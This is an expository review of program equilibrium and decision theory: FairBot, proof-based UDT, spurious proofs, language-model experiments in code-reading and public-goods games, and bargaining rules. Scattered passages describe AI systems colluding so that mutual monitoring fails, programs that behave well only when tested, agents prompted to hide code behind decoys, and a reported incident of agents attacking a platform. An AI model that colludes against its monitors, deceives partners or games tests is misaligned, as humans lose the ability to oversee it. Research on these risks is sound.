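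Oesterheld's method fails with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations, and each of these may start more. When ε is below one half, that average is above one, so the simulations can multiply without end. The program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but this fails in games where it has to punish a particular defector. If the simulation shows player 2 defecting, the program can't determine whether player 2 is exploiting the others or punishing player 3 for defecting.

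Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation each program runs. When a program simulates the others, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence, so the simulated programs run fewer levels and the process has to stop. They proved that players with a shared sequence can reach any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff. Without a shared sequence, no simulation-based programs can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

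### Programs that know only part of the code

These results all assume that a program can read the code its opponent will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. They prove that this partial information can be useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that makes whatever move the player wants and that the opponent can't tell apart from the original. Then the only equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A program that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could create this problem, because testing it would reveal nothing about how it will act in the real game.

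They also calculated outcomes for eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. With complete information, the equilibria included full cooperation, partial cooperation and mutual defection. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. FairBot was the only program that both players used with some probability in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

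The researchers next varied how much the programs knew, on a scale from 0 (nothing about the opponent) to 1 (its exact identity). Each program cooperated only if it was sure enough that its opponent was one it was willing to cooperate with. When a program had to be 80% sure, and its information came from how its opponent behaved, every equilibrium at 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the threshold fell to 0.14. When they had to be certain, they needed complete information to cooperate.

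These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about proof length, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears when the programs know a great deal about each other, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues think the general pattern matters for oversight, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or report on one another. If those systems cooperate instead, humans lose that check, so designers may sometimes want to limit what AI systems can learn about each other's code.

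## Getting cooperation out of an agent that only maximises its own goals

FairBot cooperates with other FairBots, but it has no goals. Its code doesn't mention payoffs, so it would play the same way if mutual cooperation were worth nothing and mutual defection were worth 10. Its designer maximises instead, by working out that FairBot will do well in this particular game. An agent with goals, even a CDT agent, could get the same result by handing control to FairBot before a match. But it would then have replaced its decision function, and the purpose of the research was to make that unnecessary.

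*Decision Theories* (LaVictoire, 2012) describes a tournament that a program like FairBot could not handle. Programmers submit code without knowing which games it will play. Each program can read its opponent's code and the current game's payoffs, but it can't edit itself. It therefore needs a decision function, a general rule for turning payoffs into moves. The question is whether such a rule would cooperate if nobody wrote in a condition for cooperating.

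### Choosing by proof search

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, proposed a rule of this kind. He writes the agent as a program A and its whole situation as a larger program U, which runs A and returns A's payoff. A can read the code of both programs. It then takes three steps:

1. For each possible output x, it looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if A outputs x, then U returns u".
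2. It compares all the payoffs u that it has found.
3. It outputs the x that goes with the highest one.

Soares and Fallenstein call this approach proof-based UDT, a version of updateless decision theory in which formal proofs serve as logical counterfactuals. It doesn't need a diagram showing where the agent's copies are, because a proof about U can identify them.

Suppose U is a Prisoner's Dilemma between A and an exact copy, with the payoffs used earlier. Both runs have the same code and the same input, so A can prove that their outputs match. It then proves "if A cooperates, U returns 2" and "if A defects, U returns 1", so it cooperates. Against DefectBot, it proves that cooperating returns 0 and defecting returns 1, so it defects. Against CooperateBot, it proves that cooperating returns 2 and defecting returns 3, so it defects and gains the extra point that FairBot gives up by cooperating.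 A also cooperates with a partner whose code differs from its own, as long as it can prove that the two always give the same output.

The rule also handles Retro Blackmail, in which a CDT agent turns down an edit to its own code that would protect it. Soares and Fallenstein's version of the rule goes through the outcomes from best to worst, starting with no loss. An agent using it can prove that if it refuses to pay, the instance the blackmailer runs from its original code will refuse too and no virus will appear, so the agent refuses without editing itself.

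A can take only one action, so all but one of the actions it considers are impossible. Slepnev explains why this need not mislead A. When A chooses the action with the highest proved payoff, it makes the "if" part of that conditional true. If its proof system proves only true statements, A then receives the payoff it expected, though it could still be wrong about the actions it rejects.

### Proofs that make themselves true

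Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works through a small example. An agent can take $5 or $10. For each action, it tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose that it tries 5 first for taking the $5, but tries 0 first for taking the $10. It knows this order, and it looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the system that FairBot uses. It can then reason as follows:

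1. Suppose PA can prove that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then PA can prove that the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So PA can prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", since a conditional with a false first half counts as true.
4. The agent looks for this proof first, so it records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.

So if PA can prove that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it. This argument also works inside PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the $5. The agent gets $5 when it could have had $10, although every step of its reasoning is valid. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers call such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

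The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. If the agent first tries to prove that cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 1, it proves that it will defect, and both copies get 1. This defection follows from Löb's theorem, which also leads two FairBots to cooperate.

Benson-Tilsen proved that such an agent's choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for that action. Choosing between $5 and $10, it would take the $10 if 10 was the first payoff it tried for taking the $10.

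An opponent could exploit this weakness. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by another program before doing its own reasoning. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The supplier searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the supplier finds it, and the agent checks it and takes action 1. The statement is then true, because the agent takes no other action. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10. The proof is valid, so checking it does not protect the agent.

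An agent can also find a spurious proof first by accident. Suppose the branch of U that returns 10 first runs a long computation. The ordinary proof that this branch returns 10 has to cover the computation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof doesn't have to cover that branch, so it stays about the same length. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first.

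### Repairs and their costs

LaVictoire considers some quick repairs and finds problems with each. Forbidding the agent to prove statements about its own output fails because it can prove such a statement without recognising what it is about. The agent could instead prove how the opponent would respond to each move, then look up the payoff in a table. This might stop an opponent from exploiting the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but someone has to supply a correct table, and the agent could still defect against its own copy.

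Slepnev's 2010 agent is safer because it doesn't stop at the first proof. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove, in a few more steps, that taking the $10 pays a million. It would then take the $10, which would make its first conclusion false. A sound proof system therefore has no proof of that conclusion short enough for the agent to find, provided that the limit on proof length leaves room for the extra steps. But the description of the game doesn't determine how high the limit has to be, and Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant".

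His next version, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), replaces the limit with an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists. It also adds a rule devised by Vladimir Nesov, known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether PA can prove that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. If PA is sound, this never happens, because taking the action would make a proved statement false.

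Slepnev uses Nesov's rule to prove that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's Problem. PA can prove from the code of U that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box pays $42. The two payoffs contradict each other, so PA could prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. So a sound system proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent picks the higher one. Slepnev says the proof transfers easily to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

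Changing the search order can have the same effect as Nesov's rule. If the agent tries the highest possible payoff first for every action, a proof that it won't take some action would lead it to record the highest payoff for that action. Benson-Tilsen proved that for his simple agents, this is the only search order that guarantees the best available result whatever the true payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's version is protected in the same way because it goes through the outcomes from best to worst.

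These repairs work by stopping the agent from foreseeing its own choice, and Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit itself would keep Nesov's rule or delete it. That uncertainty is a serious gap in a decision function that is supposed to need no rewriting.

The repairs are also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent would estimate its payoff from an action by assuming that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't, the assumption has probability zero and the estimate is undefined. The obvious counterpart of Nesov's rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen thinks that in a framework developed by Paul Christiano and others, this rule might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal amount.

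A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested assuming that every agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. The reply was that the random choices of different copies would have to be correlated, which is unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are independent, an agent considering defection imagines that it alone has acted at random and that its copy still cooperates. Defecting then seems to give a payoff of 3, so the agent loses its reason to cooperate.

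A test that separates genuine conditionals from spurious ones would be better. Another participant proposed counting a conditional as spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its first half. Slepnev answered that he could defeat such a test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a harder case. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA can prove that doing so yields 10. If the agent took action 1, PA could prove that it did, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 would intuitively have yielded 10.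 PA can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, so the proof of the misleading conditional doesn't rely on disproving its first half.

### Partners with different code or different payoffs

Cooperation between copies depends on a proof that their outputs match. If two maximisers have different code, the first can prove "if I cooperate, I get 2" only by proving that the second will cooperate too. But the second cooperates only if it finds no proof that defecting gets it more, so the first has to prove that this search will fail. It can't do this if both use PA, because PA can't prove that a search for a PA proof will fail. PrudentBot needs a stronger system for the same reason. FairBot is easier to reason about because it cooperates as soon as one suitable proof exists, whatever else it might find.

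Nesov's rule protects the maximiser from spurious proofs, but it makes the problem worse. If PA proved that an agent with this rule would cooperate, it would also prove that the agent wouldn't defect, and the rule would then make the agent defect. PA therefore can't prove that the agent will cooperate, so FairBot defects even if the agent would have cooperated. A partner with a stronger proof system might still be able to predict the agent.

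Benson-Tilsen's guarantee doesn't cover this match, because it requires the payoff to depend only on what the agent does, and FairBot also responds to whether the agent's move is provable.

According to a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the case of different code is moderately difficult, and the candidate solutions without an oracle worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance. A simple example is a program that cooperates if it can prove, considering only the payoffs in the table, that cooperating yields more than defecting, and otherwise defects. Suppose PA can prove that two such programs, written differently, cooperate with each other. Each can then prove that cooperating yields 2. Each can also prove that defecting yields 0, because it can prove that it won't defect. So both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem the assumed proof exists.

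These programs cooperate because of a spurious proof, and the same argument makes them cooperate with CooperateBot, even though defecting would give them a payoff of 3. In effect, they are versions of FairBot. They refer to payoffs but don't use them as a maximiser would. They defect unless they find a reason to cooperate, and they ignore any proof that defecting would give a higher payoff.

Unequal payoffs are harder still. Suppose mutual cooperation gives one player a payoff of 2 and the other 2.5. Both would gain by cooperating, but they are no longer running the same computation on the same input, so neither can assume that their outputs will match. According to the comment, "we have no foothold at all" in this case. Many such games also have several outcomes that both players prefer to mutual defection, so a rule that solved all of them would have to determine how the players divide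 the gains.

A maximiser can also lose out to a partner that doesn't respond to it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Two copies of a proof-based agent write 5 each. But a person who knows the agent predicts well can write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, because $1 is better than nothing. Against the agent, a program that always writes 9 therefore earns more than a copy of the agent would, so two copies of the agent are not a program equilibrium.

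Proof search also doesn't give the agent a way to work out what its partner could have done differently. Slepnev said in 2010 that his method explains only an agent's reasoning about its own options. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program that always chooses Low, which yields 1, when Medium would yield 2 and High would yield 3. Their procedure can prove that the program never chooses Medium, so it can prove that choosing Medium would yield 3. It may then identify Medium as the program's best option.

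Slepnev's theorem shows that an agent that only maximises its own payoff will cooperate with its copy, without first replacing its decision function, if it has an oracle and a sound proof system. Barasz and colleagues proved that cooperation between programs with different code can be robust and unexploitable, but their programs follow fixed rules rather than maximising a payoff. Neither result shows that maximisers with different code or unequal payoffs will cooperate. Achieving that is still a goal, as is finding a version of the decision procedure that works without an oracle and that an agent able to edit itself would choose to keep.

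## What current language models do in these games

The programs in the last two sections follow rules that researchers wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such rule in its code. Training shapes how it responds to a prompt (the text it receives), so researchers can only infer its decision function from its choices, if it has a stable one. If its goals stay fixed, an agent with a stable decision function should respond to changes in the payoffs or in how its partner's choice depends on its own, but not to changes in wording alone.

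### Reading and writing strategic code

To play a program game well, a model has to predict a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates, then ran the programs to check.

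The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings, so it did not depend only on familiar names. The models did worse on programs that act partly at random. The test avoids the regress that makes FairBot hard to analyse, because the partner always cooperates.

Models can also write good replies to a partner's code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini for two agents that took turns. Each agent read the other's current program, wrote a reply, and revised it using error messages and the results of trial games. In one game, both players get 11 if they both choose their first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The agents settled on 11 each almost immediately, and they also found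 the best outcome in two similar games. They did less well at collecting food together on a grid, where their results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

None of these games is a dilemma. In the three simple games, both players always get the same payoff, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. A CDT agent would also choose the best joint action if it expected its partner to do the same. The model reads its partner's code while writing its own program, but the finished program doesn't read it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that can't read code is to defect.

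### Three goals in a repeated dilemma

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested the Prisoner's Dilemma, using Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for both players. A match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. While running, a program could read its opponent's current code, and each agent saw the opponent's previous program before writing its next one.

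The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour.

The researchers gave the agents one of three prompts, all of which told them to maximise their final score:

- **Payoff-maximising:** the agent should be efficient and defend its score.
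- **Cooperative:** the agent should cooperate where possible, avoid deceiving or harming its opponent, and defend itself if necessary.
- **Deceptive:** the agent should consider misleading its opponent, including through how its code looked.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. It judged that only 9.9% of those written after the first stage showed no clear reaction to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any regularity. Payoff-maximising agents combined defence and exploitation.

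These differences closely follow the prompts. GPT-4o's input also included each agent's description of its own strategy, and the deceptive prompt told agents to describe any deception there. The classification is therefore better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of whether their code would have misled anyone.

In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to pursue. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves, and to hide the simulation behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler rule. The finished program ran the simulation but left out the decoy, so anyone reading the code could see the simulation.

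Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, even though the prompt encouraged them to mislead. Agents of every type generally scored highest against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

### Cooperation from repetition or from instructions

The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Even a CDT agent has reason to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat until the last round, because defecting causes its partner to defect next, so cooperation in these matches is not evidence of a decision function that would cooperate in a one-shot game.

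In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two agents wrote programs independently, and the programs played twenty rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

These programs tolerated differences in code that would have made CliqueBot defect. But the prompt included a request for this kind of program, a suggestion that it start by cooperating, and Tit-for-Tat as a fallback. Tit-for-Tat always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so the 305 cases don't show that comparing code made any difference.

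Instructions also matter when models can't read each other's code. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions, each controlling one player. In one game, two players bid for shares of a resource. A player's share is its bid divided by the sum of the bids, and its payoff is twice its share minus its bid. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

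When the prompt told the agents to consider only the current round, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When it told them to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. They approached the best joint outcome when the prompt explained that both would gain by bidding less and told them to signal with a low bid, match low bids, and punish exploitation. Yao and colleagues conclude that models tend to cooperate when they have a goal covering several rounds and know that both sides can gain. But in this game, the prompt had also given the agents the cooperative strategy.

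They also tested a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With two firms, each earns its output multiplied by (15 minus total output). In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75 instead, each earns about 28. The agents began at 5 and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first firm cut its output.

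Cooperation broke down near the end. In the ninth round, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent played its best response, 5.25. Hofstadter's superrational player would have stayed at 3.75 in the last round, expecting a player in the same position to do the same. The agents had made different moves earlier in the game, so they were not exact copies. But they ran the same model with the same payoffs, and their cooperation still faded as they had fewer chances left to reward or punish each other.

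Two other changes disrupted cooperation. In games with more players, the agents behaved erratically when they saw only the total of everyone's actions, although that total was enough to calculate their payoffs. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a built-in notion of fairness. Another possible explanation is that the agents couldn't tell from the total whom to reward or punish. When one player valued output much more than the other, the agents switched abruptly from cooperating to playing their best responses. Proof-based agents also have trouble with unequal payoffs.

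### Which strategies survive in a population

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs from their matches to calculate how a population would change if agents with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents always took over, displacing the agents prompted to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population with the same cooperative prompt was stable, but so was a population of deceptive agents.

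The researchers call these results approximate program equilibria. The approximation is rough because the calculation compares only three prompts given to one model, not every program a player could submit.

Duclaux and colleagues obtained exact results for their eight fixed programs, but no language model played the game. Each program scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and its partner scored -1. The eight programs form 36 pairings, including each program with a copy of itself. Both programs cooperate in 12 pairings, both defect in 11, and one exploits the other in 13. Two of those 13 results depend on the open question about proof length.

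They found three groups of equilibria:

- **Full cooperation:** each player gets 2 and chooses FairBot with a probability of at least one ninth.
- **Partial cooperation:** each player gets 1.5 on average. Both choose at random among CooperateBot and two other programs, and they both cooperate 11 times in 18.
- **Mutual defection:** each player gets nothing.

All the simulated populations reached full cooperation, but with different mixtures of programs. In some, only FairBot survived, while in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a version of Tit-for-Tat. DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs can outperform FairBot in a population of FairBots. Other sets of programs gave similar results, although with ten programs only 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

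When the programs had too little information about their opponents to sustain full cooperation, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. The threshold for full cooperation also depended on the kind of information. For programs that had to be 50% sure of their opponent, it was 0.14 when they learned about the opponent's behaviour and 0.07 when they learned how similar the opponent's code was to other programs' code.

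Cooperation is not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as agents coordinating on an outcome they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the arrangement they are in. If two AI systems are supposed to check each other, and each would gain by reporting the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation means neither reports.

They connect this to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the agents reportedly ended their own runs to get information for others. This looks like cooperation that put the individual agent at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show which decision function the agents used, or whether they cared about their own runs at all.

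Language models did help write the proofs, which are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Because Lean checked the proofs, nobody has to trust the models' reasoning, but people still need to check that the definitions capture the intended game. A model that can prove what FairBot does will not necessarily act like FairBot in a game.

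### Changing the stakes and the wording

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied both the stakes and the prompt. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

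If the players split the cost equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − p), which is more than 20 when p is below one half. A group that wants the highest expected payoff should therefore contribute nothing at low risk and 120 units in total at high risk.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. In many, all six players used the same model, which resembles playing against copies. If all six contributions depended on the same decision, an FDT agent maximising its own expected payoff would contribute nothing when p was below one half and 20 units when it was above. A CDT agent's contribution when p was high would depend on what it expected the others to do. Neither agent would contribute when p was zero, because there would be no catastrophe to prevent.

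Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk. People responded to the risk in an earlier experiment with this game. Half of the human groups met the target at 90% risk, but none did at 10%.

The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. It also hinted at an equal split, but never told the player what its goal was. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's contributions, and most models still contributed at zero risk with neutral wording. The researchers then told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player, out of 40 units.

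| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Basic prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

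When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk, but they still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk, as an agent maximising its expected payoff would if it expected the others to do the same.

The basic prompt arguably gave the models no reason to maximise their own cash, so some contributions at low risk could reflect other goals or a strong dislike of risk rather than a poor decision function. These explanations fit less well at zero risk, where contributing costs the player money and helps nobody. The models may have been following a habit of paying an equal share. The researchers tried only one wording of the goal, and the versions of Qwen and Grok they used answer without a separate reasoning stage, so other prompts or models could give different results.

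The models also struggled to respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five partners that followed fixed rules. The model made the best choices in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice was an equal share. In some games the partners always contributed nothing, so the target was unreachable. In others they always contributed 4, which met the target without the model's help. Qwen and Grok kept contributing even after the outcome was settled, wasting between 8 and 16 units per game on average. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

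Small differences between models could make a whole group fail. A group of six Gemini players reached the target in every game. When the researchers replaced one of them with Qwen, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Qwen's habit hurt the group but helped Qwen relative to its partners, because a player that contributes less than others in the same game keeps more unless everyone is certain to lose everything. In a simulated population of six agents that copied those with higher payoffs, Qwen became the most common model. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of thirty, where agents met different partners, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

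### What models answer and what they do

Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes some questions with an agreed answer and others on which decision theorists disagree. The models' views differed considerably, and those that did better on the questions with an agreed answer tended to favour EDT on the disputed questions. Each model's views were fairly consistent across different types of question. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the dataset records only what models answer, which may differ from how they act in a game.

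Huynh and colleagues compared answers with play in the 2026 models they tested, although their questions were about expected payoffs, not predictors or copies. During some games, they asked one player in a separate conversation which plan would pay more on average: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but they contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk. Qwen and Grok mostly answered that contributing nothing would pay more, but contributed anyway.

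A model that favours taking one box when asked about Newcomb's Problem might not cooperate with its copy. The evidence for this is indirect, because an agent that strongly dislikes risk could answer the payoff question correctly and still contribute when the risk is low. The researchers could have ruled out this explanation by asking the question at zero risk, but they asked it only at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%.

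## Bargaining with partners who want different things

Two copies of a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma only have to settle whether to cooperate. Agents with different goals also have to settle the terms, because many different agreements may leave both of them better off than no agreement. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so both gain if they trade at any price in between, and neither gains if they can't agree. But a price of $5,001 gives almost all of the $3,000 gain to the buyer, and $7,999 gives almost all of it to the owner.

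Agents that can read each other's code still have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, since program equilibria include very unequal divisions as well as equal ones. Game theorists have proposed principles for choosing a division, but these can conflict. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Suppose agents A and B are dividing $100, and A values every dollar equally while B's utility grows with the square root of its money. The Nash solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $61.80 and B $38.20. If each insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to $104.87, and they may end up with nothing.

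### A rule for answering low offers

In the Ultimatum Game, a Proposer suggests how to split $10 and a Responder accepts or rejects the split. If the Responder rejects it, both get nothing. They play only once. A CDT or EDT Responder offered $1 sees a choice between $1 and nothing, so it accepts. A Proposer who knows this offers $1.

An updateless Responder also considers how its policy affects the offer. If a CDT Proposer can predict the Responder, the Responder's best policy is to reject everything below $9. The Proposer then offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. But if both players are updateless, each wants the other to adapt to its policy. Yudkowsky called this "precommitment warfare" and knew of no formal solution.

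He suggests an informal one. Suppose the Responder thinks $5 is fair. If it rejected every lower offer, two players whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. If it accepted every lower offer, the Proposer would offer $1. So it always accepts $5 or more, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the Proposer gains nothing by making them.

A Proposer who offers q dollars keeps 10 − q if the Responder accepts. The Proposer expects less than $5 whenever the probability of acceptance is below 5/(10 − q), which is 5/6 for an offer of $4. In his example, Yudkowsky raises this fraction to the power 1.01, making it slightly smaller. The table shows the results, calculated from rounded probabilities, next to how often people accepted each offer in one experiment he cites.

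| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People also make low offers unprofitable, but they punish them much more severely than the rule does. Yudkowsky thinks this could make sense if some Responders are too soft. Suppose most Responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, which gives the Proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it 90% of the time, which gives the Proposer $6.30. If more than one Responder in 14 is soft, a Proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5. The other Responders then have to reject $3 more often to discourage such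 offers.

Players lose money under this rule when they honestly disagree about what is fair. If the Proposer thinks a fair split gives the Responder $4, the Responder rejects the offer 17% of the time, and their expected total falls from $10 to $8.30. The loss shrinks as their ideas of fairness get closer. If those ideas differ by one cent, the Responder rejects about one offer in 500.

This result is not Pareto optimal, meaning another outcome would make at least one player better off and neither worse off. Both would gain if the Responder always accepted the $4. But then Proposers would have a reason to claim that $4 was fair. Yudkowsky proposed the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both be Pareto optimal and give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions.

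A Proposer can protect itself in the same way. If a program accepts nothing below $9, the Proposer can offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so whoever made the program stubborn expects at most $4.95. Yudkowsky applies this defense only to stubbornness that someone designed. A farmer, for example, would gain nothing by refusing a poor harvest as unfair.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a post on the same forum, generalises the idea to games with any number of players. Each player specifies the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from those everyone accepts. The post proves that such an outcome exists if each player has an acceptable response to anything the others do and those responses satisfy a continuity condition.

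In one of its examples, two players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where full cooperation gives each of them 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. It will accept less than 1.1, but only if the other's payoff also falls below 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit it gives up. They end up cooperating about 77% of the time and get about 0.77 each. This is less than they would get from full cooperation, because both claimed special treatment, but much more than the 0 they would get if negotiations collapsed.

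Neither method determines which outcome is fair. Yudkowsky uses $5 because it is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain according to what each player contributes. He acknowledges that he hasn't derived this choice from any principle of decision theory. His rule also requires the Responder to know how much the Proposer would gain, but the owner of the used car may not know what the car is worth to the buyer.

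### Threats and the race to commit

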